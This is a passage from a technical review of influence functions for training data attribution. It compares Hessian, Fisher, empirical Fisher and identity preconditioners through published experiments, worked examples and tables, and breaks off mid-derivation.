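The Hessian of a real network can have negative eigenvalues too large for light damping to correct. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023), the lowest eigenvalue of a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, was about −5, while the regularization used in training was about 0.0001. Damping would need a λ above 5 to make every eigenvalue positive, which would remove most of the differences that the Hessian was supposed to supply. Hong and colleagues suggest that the negative eigenvalues may come from the network's own curvature, which the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out.

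### How accuracy changes with network size

The scores can still work in practice. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this success extended to other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, using a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, which avoids solver error. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one example at a time and continued training from the same parameters for another 7,500 steps. For the test point with the highest loss, they measured the Spearman correlation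 between the resulting changes in loss and the influence scores over the top 16.6% of training examples.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay penalizes large parameters and adds the same positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it removes flat directions. The Hessian of the network trained without it was singular and needed damping of 0.001. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 units, and dropped considerably at a depth of eight layers. In one over-parameterized network, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

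They then used standard image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
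| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, accuracy falls from the smallest network to the largest on both datasets. Weight decay itself helps less consistently, and on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks did better without it. Each entry is based on a single test image and its 40 most influential training images. If there were no relationship, a rank correlation over 40 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the lowest values on MNIST are hard to distinguish from one another or from zero.

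The correlation also depends on which test and training examples are chosen. For the small network on a tenth of MNIST, Basu and colleagues found correlations between 0.38 and 0.92 for the most influential training images, depending on the test image. The correlations were much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of the scores, so even in this favourable case the scores were reliable only for the highest-scoring training images.

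Their last experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more epochs. All the correlations were below 0.15. As a control, they trained for two more epochs on all the data, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. The ImageNet result therefore shows more about single-image retraining as a test than about the Hessian, and Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead.

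### How much of the fragility came from the evaluation

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated each Iris experiment 50 times with new random initializations and tested whether network depth or width affected the correlation. Neither had a significant effect, and they attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

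The replication is less decisive than it looks because Epifano and colleagues computed gradients for the last layer only, and on Iris they also retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a softmax classifier is a logistic regression on their outputs, so its loss is convex. Depth and width may have little effect on the accuracy of influence estimates in this setting but still reduce it substantially when the whole network is retrained.

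On larger networks the decline returned. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each, and found a significant correlation only for the small network on MNIST. Here they blame the measurements, for three reasons:

- Spearman correlation ignores size. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, one in which the predicted changes match the true ones up to a scale factor and one in which they differ widely. This is a fair warning about high correlations, but it does not explain low ones.
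- Retraining from the trained parameters may leave the minimum. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly after an example was removed. On MNIST it jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the parameters had left the neighbourhood in which the formula applies.
- The effect of one example shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing an example changes its weight by 1/150 on Iris and by 1/60,000 on MNIST, so on MNIST there is much less signal to set against the noise of retraining.

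The second reason can also be held against the scores, because a user who wants to know what retraining does can reasonably count such jumps. A score that cannot predict them is wrong about the outcome, whatever the cause. Basu and colleagues had also compared retraining from scratch with retraining from the trained parameters, and got similar correlations from both. Epifano and colleagues concede that they could not find exactly where the evaluation breaks down. Their paper casts doubt on the effect of depth and width in small networks, but it does not settle what causes the poor results on large ones.

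### Which assumption matters most

Schioppa and colleagues examined the assumptions and found that convexity matters less than people had thought. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, then for every small ε there is exactly one point near θ* at which the gradient equals the gradient at θ*. This point moves at the rate −H⁻¹g(z), as in the classical formula. If θ* is a strict local minimum, so is the nearby point. The derivation therefore doesn't need a global minimum, and if training stopped early, the formula tracks the point with the same leftover gradient. The result is local, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* also notes, so starting from a different trained network may give different scores.

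The formula can also handle a singular Hessian if we hold the parameters fixed along directions with zero eigenvalues and apply it to the rest. In practice, Schioppa and colleagues keep the directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues, so directions with large negative eigenvalues can remain.

These repairs cannot guarantee that retraining ends up at the nearby point. Consider a single parameter with curvature μ, trained with step size η. Let d be how far one unit of extra weight on example z has shifted the parameter so far. Each step changes d by −η(g + μd), where g is the gradient on z. If μ is positive and the steps are small, d settles at −g/μ, which is the influence function. If μ is −0.1, with η = 1 and g = 1, d goes from 0 to −1, −2.1 and −3.31, and reaches about −15.9 after ten steps, while −g/μ is +10. When the curvature is negative, two training runs that differ only in the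 weight of one example therefore move further apart with every step.

For networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, Schioppa and colleagues derive an upper bound on this distance that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. The actual distance could be much smaller than the bound, so they measured it in two models: BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They continued training from a checkpoint with additional weight on 16 examples, using the same batch order and other random choices as the unmodified run. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

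A second experiment tested the scores themselves. The researchers chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, lowered the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training, again with identical random choices. At each step, they correlated the resulting 512 changes in test loss with the scores computed at the start. They repeated the procedure nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, and it faded more slowly. Because the runs being compared shared every random choice, noise between runs cannot explain the fading.

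They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and should be evaluated and used accordingly. To correct a wrong prediction, for example, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On BERT this worked far better than relabelling random examples that carried the predicted label, while on the ResNet the success rate rose by only 2%.

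Raw gradient products also lost their predictive power in the same experiments, so the fading is not specific to the Hessian. Another failure affected only the Hessian scores, which never predicted anything when computed with conjugate gradient, a common iterative solver that requires positive eigenvalues. A related solver without this requirement restored some predictive power, so an apparent failure of the Hessian can be a failure of the solver.

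### The case for the Hessian

Of the three preconditioners, only the Hessian is derived by asking how retraining without an example would change the model. The Fisher kernel began as a measure of similarity, and the plain dot product ignores how the other examples affect the change in parameters. When the assumptions hold, the Hessian-based score is the derivative of the test loss with respect to an example's weight, so any matrix that gives different scores gives the wrong derivative.

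In a logistic regression model, Koh and Liang used the full influence score to identify training images of 7s that were harmful to a test image of a 7. With the identity as preconditioner, no training 7 can count as harmful to a test 7. Each gradient in their model is the image multiplied by a number whose sign depends only on the label. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two gradients is never negative if the labels agree and never positive if they differ. Koh and Liang did not confirm by retraining that these 7s were harmful, but retraining had confirmed such scores for the ten-digit version of the model.

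In a second example, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 hospital patients to predict readmission. They first removed most of the children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four were readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest. Hardly any other patients constrained the parameter for being a child, and an inverse Hessian enlarges the gradient along directions that the data constrain weakly.

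This argument only partly applies to deep networks. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard ways of making the Hessian invertible move the score away from the leave-one-out effect that justified it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of the mismatch with retraining to such changes in what the score measures, and only a small part to errors in the calculation. A damped Hessian or a Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore no longer the matrix in the derivation, and experiments have to determine whether it predicts the effect of retraining better than the identity does.

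## The Fisher information and its stand-ins

The Hessian describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The Fisher information describes how fast the model's predictions change when the parameters move. For a classifier it is

F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[∇ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) ∇ log p(y | xᵢ, θ)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | xᵢ, θ).

F uses inputs xᵢ from the training set and labels y from the model, so the training labels affect F only through the fitted parameters.

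### The curvature of the predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over labels drawn from p. It is zero if the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If we compare the model's predictions before and after a small parameter step δ, and average over the training inputs, the divergence is about

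½ δᵀFδ.

The expansion has no term linear in δ because the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0. The Fisher information is therefore the Hessian of the divergence, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

For example, a binary logistic regression with one parameter θ gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θx)). Let x = 1 and p = 0.9. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 for label 1 and −0.9 for label 0. Weighting the squared derivatives by the model's probabilities gives F = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If θ rises by 0.1, the formula predicts a divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.1² = 0.00045. The probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.9086, which gives a divergence of 0.00044.

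The inverse Fisher gives the most weight to directions in which the parameters can move without changing the predictions much. Since a divergence is never negative, F has no negative eigenvalues. It has a zero eigenvalue for any direction that leaves the predictions on the training inputs unchanged.

An average of outer products can equal a matrix of second derivatives because of the identity

∇² log p = ∇²p/p − (∇ log p)(∇ log p)ᵀ.

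When we average over labels drawn from p, the first term on the right becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. F therefore equals the average of −∇² log p. If the labels come from another distribution, the first term need not average to zero.

### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

To relate F to the Hessian of the training loss, we separate the network from the loss. Let f(x, θ) be the network's outputs, which for a classifier are the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The chain rule gives

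H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₘ rᵢₘ ∇²fₘ(xᵢ, θ).

Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Aᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The residual rᵢₘ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the m-th output. For squared error it is the prediction minus the target, and for cross-entropy it is the predicted probability of class m, minus 1 if m is the correct class. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Only the second sum, the residual term, contains second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters.

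Suppose a model has the single output f = θ² and the loss ½(θ² − y)². At θ = 2 the derivative of the output is 4, so G = 16 for every target y. The second derivative of the output is 2, so the residual term is 2(4 − y) and H = 16 + 2(4 − y). H is therefore 16 when y = 4, 18 when y = 3, and −2 when y = 13.

The residual term is zero if the model is linear in its parameters, because every ∇²f is then zero, so the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are equal for linear and logistic regression, however badly the model fits. The residual term is also zero if the network fits every output exactly, because every residual is then zero. It can be nonzero at a minimum of the training loss, where the residuals multiplied by the first derivatives of the outputs must sum to zero, but the same residuals multiplied by the second derivatives may not.

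Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference between the Hessian and G by a quantity that grows with the summed residuals, so the bound shrinks as the fit improves. For classifiers, however, G shrinks as well. In the binary case, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual has size 0.01 and the curvature of the loss in the output is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Both go to zero at the same rate, so the residual term need not become small relative to G, and its relative size matters when we invert the matrix. With squared error, the curvature in the output stays at 1, so this problem does not arise. Hong and colleagues point out that influence functions may tolerate some errors in the matrix but be sensitive to others, so the relative size of the residual term may not show how much omitting it changes the scores.

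For a softmax classifier, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information:

1. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and e the vector with a 1 for the label y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of log p(y | x) is Jᵀ(e − p).
2. If y comes from the model, the average of (e − p)(e − p)ᵀ is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Each input therefore contributes Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J to F.
3. The second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the outputs are also diag(p) − ppᵀ, whatever the label. Each input contributes the same matrix to G.

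The argument works whenever the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. This holds for exponential families when the network outputs the natural parameters. It also holds for squared error, which corresponds to the log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance 1. If the second derivative does depend on the label, G and F can differ, because G uses the training label while F averages over labels drawn from the model.

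### Labels from the model or from the data

The empirical Fisher uses the training labels in place of labels drawn from the model. In the logistic regression above, with p = 0.9 and x = 1, this makes a large difference for a single example:

| Training label | Gradient of the loss | Hessian | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (likely) | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 (unlikely) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

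If ten training examples have this input and nine of them have label 1, the average of the last column is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, the same as the Fisher. If all ten have label 1, the average is 0.01. The empirical Fisher equals the Fisher here only if the labels occur as often as the model predicts.

Replacing the Fisher with the empirical Fisher can erase the signal that a user of attribution is looking for. Suppose this example is the only one in the training set. With the Fisher as preconditioner, its score with itself is 0.1²/0.09 ≈ 0.11 if the label is likely and 0.9²/0.09 = 9 if it is unlikely, so a surprising label stands out. With the empirical Fisher, the score is 1 in both cases (0.01/0.01 and 0.81/0.81). The same happens in a network whose n training gradients are linearly independent, which is possible once it has at least as many parameters as examples. The undamped empirical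 Fisher, inverted on the directions those gradients span, then gives every training example a self-score of exactly n and every pair of training examples a score of zero. Ranking examples by self-score to find wrong labels, as Koh and Liang did with the Hessian, would be useless. Damping restores the differences. With λ = 0.1, the self-score in the one-example case is 0.09 for the likely label and 0.89 for the unlikely one.

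Kunstner and colleagues object to the empirical Fisher as a measure of curvature on several grounds. Despite its name, it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher, because its samples come from the wrong distribution. The term is also confusing because many statisticians use it for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher, which combines training inputs with model labels. Third-party versions of K-FAC have used the empirical Fisher, although K-FAC was designed for the true one.

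The empirical Fisher is often defended as a Gauss-Newton matrix. Formally it is one, since we can choose to count everything up to the probability of the training label as the network and only the negative logarithm as the loss. Kunstner and colleagues answer that this split loses the property that justified the Gauss-Newton matrix. In least squares, the empirical Fisher is the average of r² ∇f ∇fᵀ, which goes to zero as the residuals r do, while the Fisher approaches the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues would therefore amend the definition to allow only splits in which the slope of the outer function can reach zero. This excludes the split above, because the slope of −log p is never zero for a probability p.

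Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher agrees with the Fisher near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data to recover it. Being near a minimum is therefore not enough to justify substituting one for the other. The earlier example of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how the first condition can fail. The Hessian and the Fisher are both 1, but the empirical Fisher is the average squared gradient, (9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4 = 12.5. The loss corresponds to a normal distribution with variance 1, whereas these data have a variance of 12.5, and more data with the same spread would not bring the two matrices closer.

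High accuracy does not ensure that the empirical Fisher approximates the Fisher well. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the misspecified models classified at least 85% of the points correctly and the well-specified one only 73%, yet the approximation was good only for the well-specified one. Deep networks are flexible enough to be well specified, but they usually have too many parameters for the amount of data and fit the training labels almost perfectly, which drives the empirical Fisher towards zero.

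Most of the paper's experiments concern optimization. On the Boston housing data, preconditioning with the empirical Fisher gave an update that pointed almost opposite to the one given by the Fisher, though the empirical Fisher worked well on the a1a dataset. Attribution usually happens at the end of training, so failures far from a minimum matter less for it.

The empirical Fisher's merit is that it measures noise. At a minimum of the training loss, it is the covariance matrix of the training gradients, so its inverse shrinks directions in which they vary a lot. Suppose a model estimates the means of two equally large groups, with variances of 1 and 100. The Hessian weights the groups equally, while the empirical Fisher makes scores within the noisier group 100 times smaller relative to those in the other. This may be desirable if the score is meant to measure similarity, but it gives the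 wrong answer about retraining, because the Hessian alone determines how far each mean moves when its examples are reweighted. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that adapting to noise might explain why optimizers based on the empirical Fisher work in practice, but say the idea has been little studied. They also reject convenience as a reason to use it, because drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

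### Explaining predictions with the Fisher kernel

The Fisher kernel measures similarity, so its use does not depend on any claim about retraining. *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that learning a function with this kernel amounts to penalizing the size of the function's values, averaged over the model's own distribution.

In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues used the kernel to find training examples that account for a whole set of test predictions. They selected the examples with Sequential Bayesian Quadrature, which greedily adds the training example that brings a weighted sum of the selected examples' whitened gradients closest to the average whitened gradient of the test set. A near-copy of a selected example adds almost nothing, so the selection stays varied.

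They tested the method on three tasks:

- A convolutional network for MNIST classified 98.89% of the test images of 4s and 9s correctly. Khanna and colleagues selected 300 training images that best accounted for the errors on these digits, removed the first 50, 100, 200 or all 300, and retrained. Accuracy improved up to 200 removals and fell at 300, while removing random images generally lowered it. They had chosen the images using errors on the same test set, so the gain supports the forecast about those predictions but does not establish that the cleaned model is better on new images.
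- In a spam dataset of 4,137 training emails, they kept 500 correctly labelled and flipped 20% of the remaining labels. They then selected emails that accounted for errors on the 500. This found more of the flipped labels than Koh and Liang's self-scores, and correcting them gave better test accuracy. However, the self-scores made no use of the errors on the clean emails, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matrix.
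- For two logistic regression tasks, they selected small subsets of the data to train on. The resulting models fitted the test data better than models trained on random subsets or on coresets, subsets designed to preserve the training likelihood.

On the choice of preconditioner, they report only that replacing the Fisher information with the identity significantly affected performance, so they kept the full kernel.

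Khanna and colleagues also claim that influence functions are a special case of their method. They argue that for a negative log-likelihood the Hessian can be replaced by products of first derivatives. Their proof takes the equation that sets the gradient of the training loss to zero at the optimum, differentiates it, and concludes that the second derivatives are zero too. But the gradient is zero only at the optimum, so this step is invalid. For example, x² has zero slope at x = 0 but a second derivative of 2. If the conclusion were true, the Hessian would be zero and have no inverse. For the Hessian to equal the empirical Fisher, as their argument needs, the average of ∇²p/p over the training labels must be zero. This holds approximately under the two conditions of Kunstner and colleagues, a correct model and enough data, but not in general.

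The claim has two other problems. First, the special case they name is the practical Fisher kernel, which uses the identity, but their equality would put the empirical Fisher between the gradients. Second, the selection rules differ. For one test example, the quadrature method first picks the training example with the largest score(train, test)²/score(train, train), which ignores the sign of the score and divides out the length of the whitened training gradient. In the earlier two-parameter example, it would pick C, while the influence function ranks B first.

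### What the damped Gauss-Newton score predicts

The Gauss-Newton matrix has a better link to influence functions, although not to leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues trace the mismatch between retraining and the damped Gauss-Newton score to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the score describes changes around the trained ones. A network with many minima can end up in a different one. This is the warm-start gap.
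2. Damping penalizes any move away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty. This is the proximity gap.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer. This is the non-convergence gap.
4. The score extrapolates in a straight line from an infinitesimal change in weight to a full removal, which causes a linearization error.
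5. Approximate methods for applying the inverse matrix add a solver error.

They describe the first three as gaps rather than errors because each comes from asking a different question. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the third. Suppose training stopped at θ = 3 instead of 4. Retraining to convergence without the 10 gives 2, a change of −1. But training to convergence on all four numbers would have moved θ by +1, so the removal accounts for −2. The influence formula, evaluated at θ = 3, predicts −7/4 = −1.75, closer to the removal's effect of −2 than to the total change of −1.

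Bae and colleagues then define an objective that includes the first three differences on purpose. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, converged or not, and let ε be the weight taken away from example z, so that ε = 1/n corresponds to removal. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

θ(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss lies above its tangent. If ℓ(f, yᵢ) is the loss as a function of the outputs, then

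Dᵢ(f, fˢ) = ℓ(f, yᵢ) − ℓ(fˢ, yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(fˢ, yᵢ)ᵀ(f − fˢ).

Minimizing the PBRF objective raises the loss on z while keeping the predictions on the training set and the parameters close to what they were. For cross-entropy, Dᵢ is the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one, and the training label drops out. For a small step δ, the whole objective is then approximately

½ δᵀFδ − ε g(z)ᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖².

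Its minimum is at δ = ε(F + λI)⁻¹g(z). The dot product of this δ with the test gradient is ε times the relevance score with the damped Fisher as preconditioner. Here the Fisher is exactly the Hessian of the divergence at θˢ. The divergence has zero slope at the old predictions, so the residual term in its Hessian is zero there even if the network fits the training labels poorly.

To measure the five sources, Bae and colleagues trained a base model, removed 20 random training examples one at a time, and compared the outputs of the resulting models on the training set. For logistic regression, all five were small. In multilayer perceptrons, an autoencoder, convolutional networks and a small transformer language model, the first three dominated, and the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the transformer,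 which they stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

They also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss on MNIST. The table gives Pearson and Spearman correlations between the influence scores and the changes under retraining from the original initialization (cold start), retraining from the trained parameters (warm start), and the PBRF.

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
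|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A rank correlation over 20 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.23 when the two quantities are unrelated, so all the cold-start rank correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is far beyond chance for most networks. It is weakest for LeNet, where the ranks agree only moderately, so the Pearson correlation of 0.93 probably depends on a few large effects.

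In further experiments with a multilayer perceptron, more weight decay reduced all five sources of discrepancy, and a wider network had a smaller linearization error. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so a score can approximate its target more accurately while that target moves further from the result of retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

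Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for judging influence estimates, since it can still identify influential or mislabelled examples. It gives a well-defined target for testing solvers. Using it to defend the Gauss-Newton matrix is partly circular, because the PBRF contains the same damping and trained parameters as the score, and its second-order expansion gives exactly that matrix. For developers who want to predict the effect of deleting data and retraining, the correlation between influence estimates and the actual effect is still near zero. The experiments also used only the Gauss-Newton matrix, so they don't show how well the full Hessian or the identity would have predicted the PBRF.

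### Error bounds for Fisher-based estimates

The remaining possibility is to keep true retraining as the target and ask how much accuracy the Fisher sacrifices compared with the Hessian. Lev and Wilson (2026), in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, analyse how the errors of both kinds of estimate behave as the dataset grows. The 2024 preprint, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, proves bounds under these conditions:

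- The loss on every example is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above a fixed positive constant, and any regularizer is convex.
- The second derivatives of the loss change at a limited rate as the parameters move. The same is true of the network's outputs, their gradients and the test quantity.
- The loss is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential family whose natural parameters are the model's outputs, and its curvature in the outputs is bounded.

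With the other constants held fixed, the error in the predicted change of the test loss after one removal is at most of the order of

- 1/n² for the Hessian, and
- 1/n² + c·E/n for the Fisher.

E is the sum of the sizes of the residuals over the training set, and c is proportional to how fast the gradients of the outputs can change. The additional term comes from omitting the residual term from the Hessian. It is zero if the model is linear in its parameters, because then c = 0, or if the model fits every label exactly, because then E = 0.

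Between these two cases the guarantee is weak. Removing one example has an effect of order 1/n, so the bound on the error must shrink faster than that to be useful. This requires E to go to zero, which is also Lev and Wilson's condition for convergence. Since E is a sum, it normally grows with the dataset. With 1,000 examples and an average residual of 0.1, E is 100 and E/n is 0.1, while 1/n is 0.001. The actual error of the Fisher estimate may be much smaller than its upper bound, and a larger bound does not prove that the Fisher does worse than the Hessian. The convexity condition also excludes ordinary deep networks.

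Lev and Wilson's analysis extends influence estimates to regularizers with kinks, such as a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters. After computing the Fisher-based step, they choose the parameters that minimize the penalty plus the squared distance from the result of that step, with distance measured by F.

Lev and Wilson's experiments go beyond the conditions of the theorems. Using a ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network on a CIFAR-10 subset of planes and cars, they scored the influence of training images on the 30 test images with the highest loss. The Fisher and Hessian scores identified the same influential images and never differed by as much as 20% of the largest score. This agreement suggests that the residual term mattered little there, but they did not check either set of scores against retraining.

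In another experiment, Lev and Wilson used a two-layer network with 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay to predict income from census data. They estimated the test loss by approximating models trained without 6,000 of the examples, about a fifth of the training set, and averaging over five such omissions. The Fisher-based estimate followed the true test loss throughout training and took about half as long as the Hessian-based estimate, which failed to converge to the correct value. They had expected the Hessian to be ill-conditioned in this network, so the result favours the Fisher over a Hessian with too little regularization, but doesn't show how a well-damped Hessian would have performed.

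## The identity and the length of training

The identity, which Grad-Dot uses as its preconditioner, contains no information about the model or the other training examples. Grad-Dot has its own derivation as an estimate of how much the test loss would fall if the model took one gradient step on the training example. Whether it also predicts the effect of retraining depends on the curvature of the loss and the length of training.

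### One step on one example

A gradient step of size η on the training example z moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg(z). To first order, the test loss changes by the product of this move and the test gradient:

L(test, θ − ηg(z)) ≈ L(test, θ) − η g(test)ᵀ g(z).

The test loss therefore falls by about η times the Grad-Dot score, and a positive score again means a helpful example. The derivation only requires a small step. The model need not be at a minimum, the loss need not be convex, and no matrix has to be inverted.

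The earlier model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with θ = 4 and a test value of 5. The test gradient is −1 and the gradient on the 10 is −6, so the score is their product, 6. A step of size 0.01 on the 10 moves θ to 4.06 and lowers the test loss by 0.058, close to the predicted 0.06. A step of size 0.5 moves θ to 7, past the test value, and raises the test loss by 1.5, although the formula predicts a fall of 3.

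### Adding up the steps

Training consists of many such steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with a training run that uses one example per step, and credit each example with the fall in test loss at every step that used it. The credits of all the examples add up to the total fall in test loss over the run. Replacing each fall with its first-order estimate gives the score they call TracIn:

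TracIn(train, test) = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(test)ᵀ gₜ(train).

The sum runs over the steps t that used the training example, ηₜ is the step size, and gₜ is a gradient at the parameters just before the step. If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's product is divided by b.

Computing this sum requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses k checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

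TracInCP(train, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(test)ᵀ gᵢ(train), for i = 1, …, k.

The checkpoint formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, with a constant step size, and that the gradients at a checkpoint resemble those at the step that used the example. One can also read the formula as the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint, which makes it possible to score examples outside the training set.

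Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximations on MNIST with a 240,000-parameter network. The first-order estimates correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in test loss at each step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss flattens. Grad-Dot at the final model can therefore differ considerably from TracIn, even though both use the identity.

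The TracIn paper also reports a search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. The researchers changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the most plausible wrong class, trained a ResNet-56, and ranked the images by each one's influence score on itself. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracIn and less than half with influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer, where the researchers could invert the Hessian directly, so solver error does not explain the gap. But TracIn also combined several checkpoints, and an early one found more mislabelled deer and frogs while a later one found more mislabelled trucks. The experiment does not separate the benefit of using the identity from the benefit of combining checkpoints.

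Unlike leave-one-out retraining, TracIn credits each of the hundred near-copies in the earlier example whenever a training step on that copy lowers the test loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does help explain how the model came to its prediction, but it is an error when TracIn is used to predict the effect of deleting a single example.

### What later steps do to earlier ones

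The main objection to TracIn as a forecast is that it records the effect of a step when the step happens and leaves out how later steps change that effect. If an example moves the parameters, every later step starts from a different point and has a different gradient. If the displacement is small, a later step of size η multiplies it by approximately I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the batch in that step. With η = 0.1, a displacement along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by a tenth at every step, so 0.5% remains after 50 steps. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, 99.5% remains, but TracIn counts both displacements in full.

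Unrolled differentiation includes these later effects. It computes the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of one example by applying the chain rule through every step of training. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not require convergence and can capture randomness such as the order of the batches. The standard computation needs a lot of memory because it stores all the intermediate parameters. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, by 2024 exact unrolling had been used only on models with up to 300,000 parameters. A less demanding method called HYDRA sets the Hessians to zero, which removes the later effects. In the same paper's experiments on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, an accurate approximation of the Hessian was important for good scores.

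### From the identity to the inverse Hessian

Unrolling can be done by hand for a quadratic loss, and the result connects Grad-Dot with the influence function. As before, let d be the parameter shift per unit of additional weight on example z as gradient descent continues from the minimum. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue μ, each step changes d by −η(b + μd), where b is the component of g(z) along that eigenvector. Starting from zero, T steps give

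d = −ηb[1 + (1 − ημ) + … + (1 − ημ)^(T−1)].

The bracket is a geometric series, so d = −b(1 − (1 − ημ)^T)/μ.

With aₖ and bₖ again denoting the components of the test and training gradients, the score becomes

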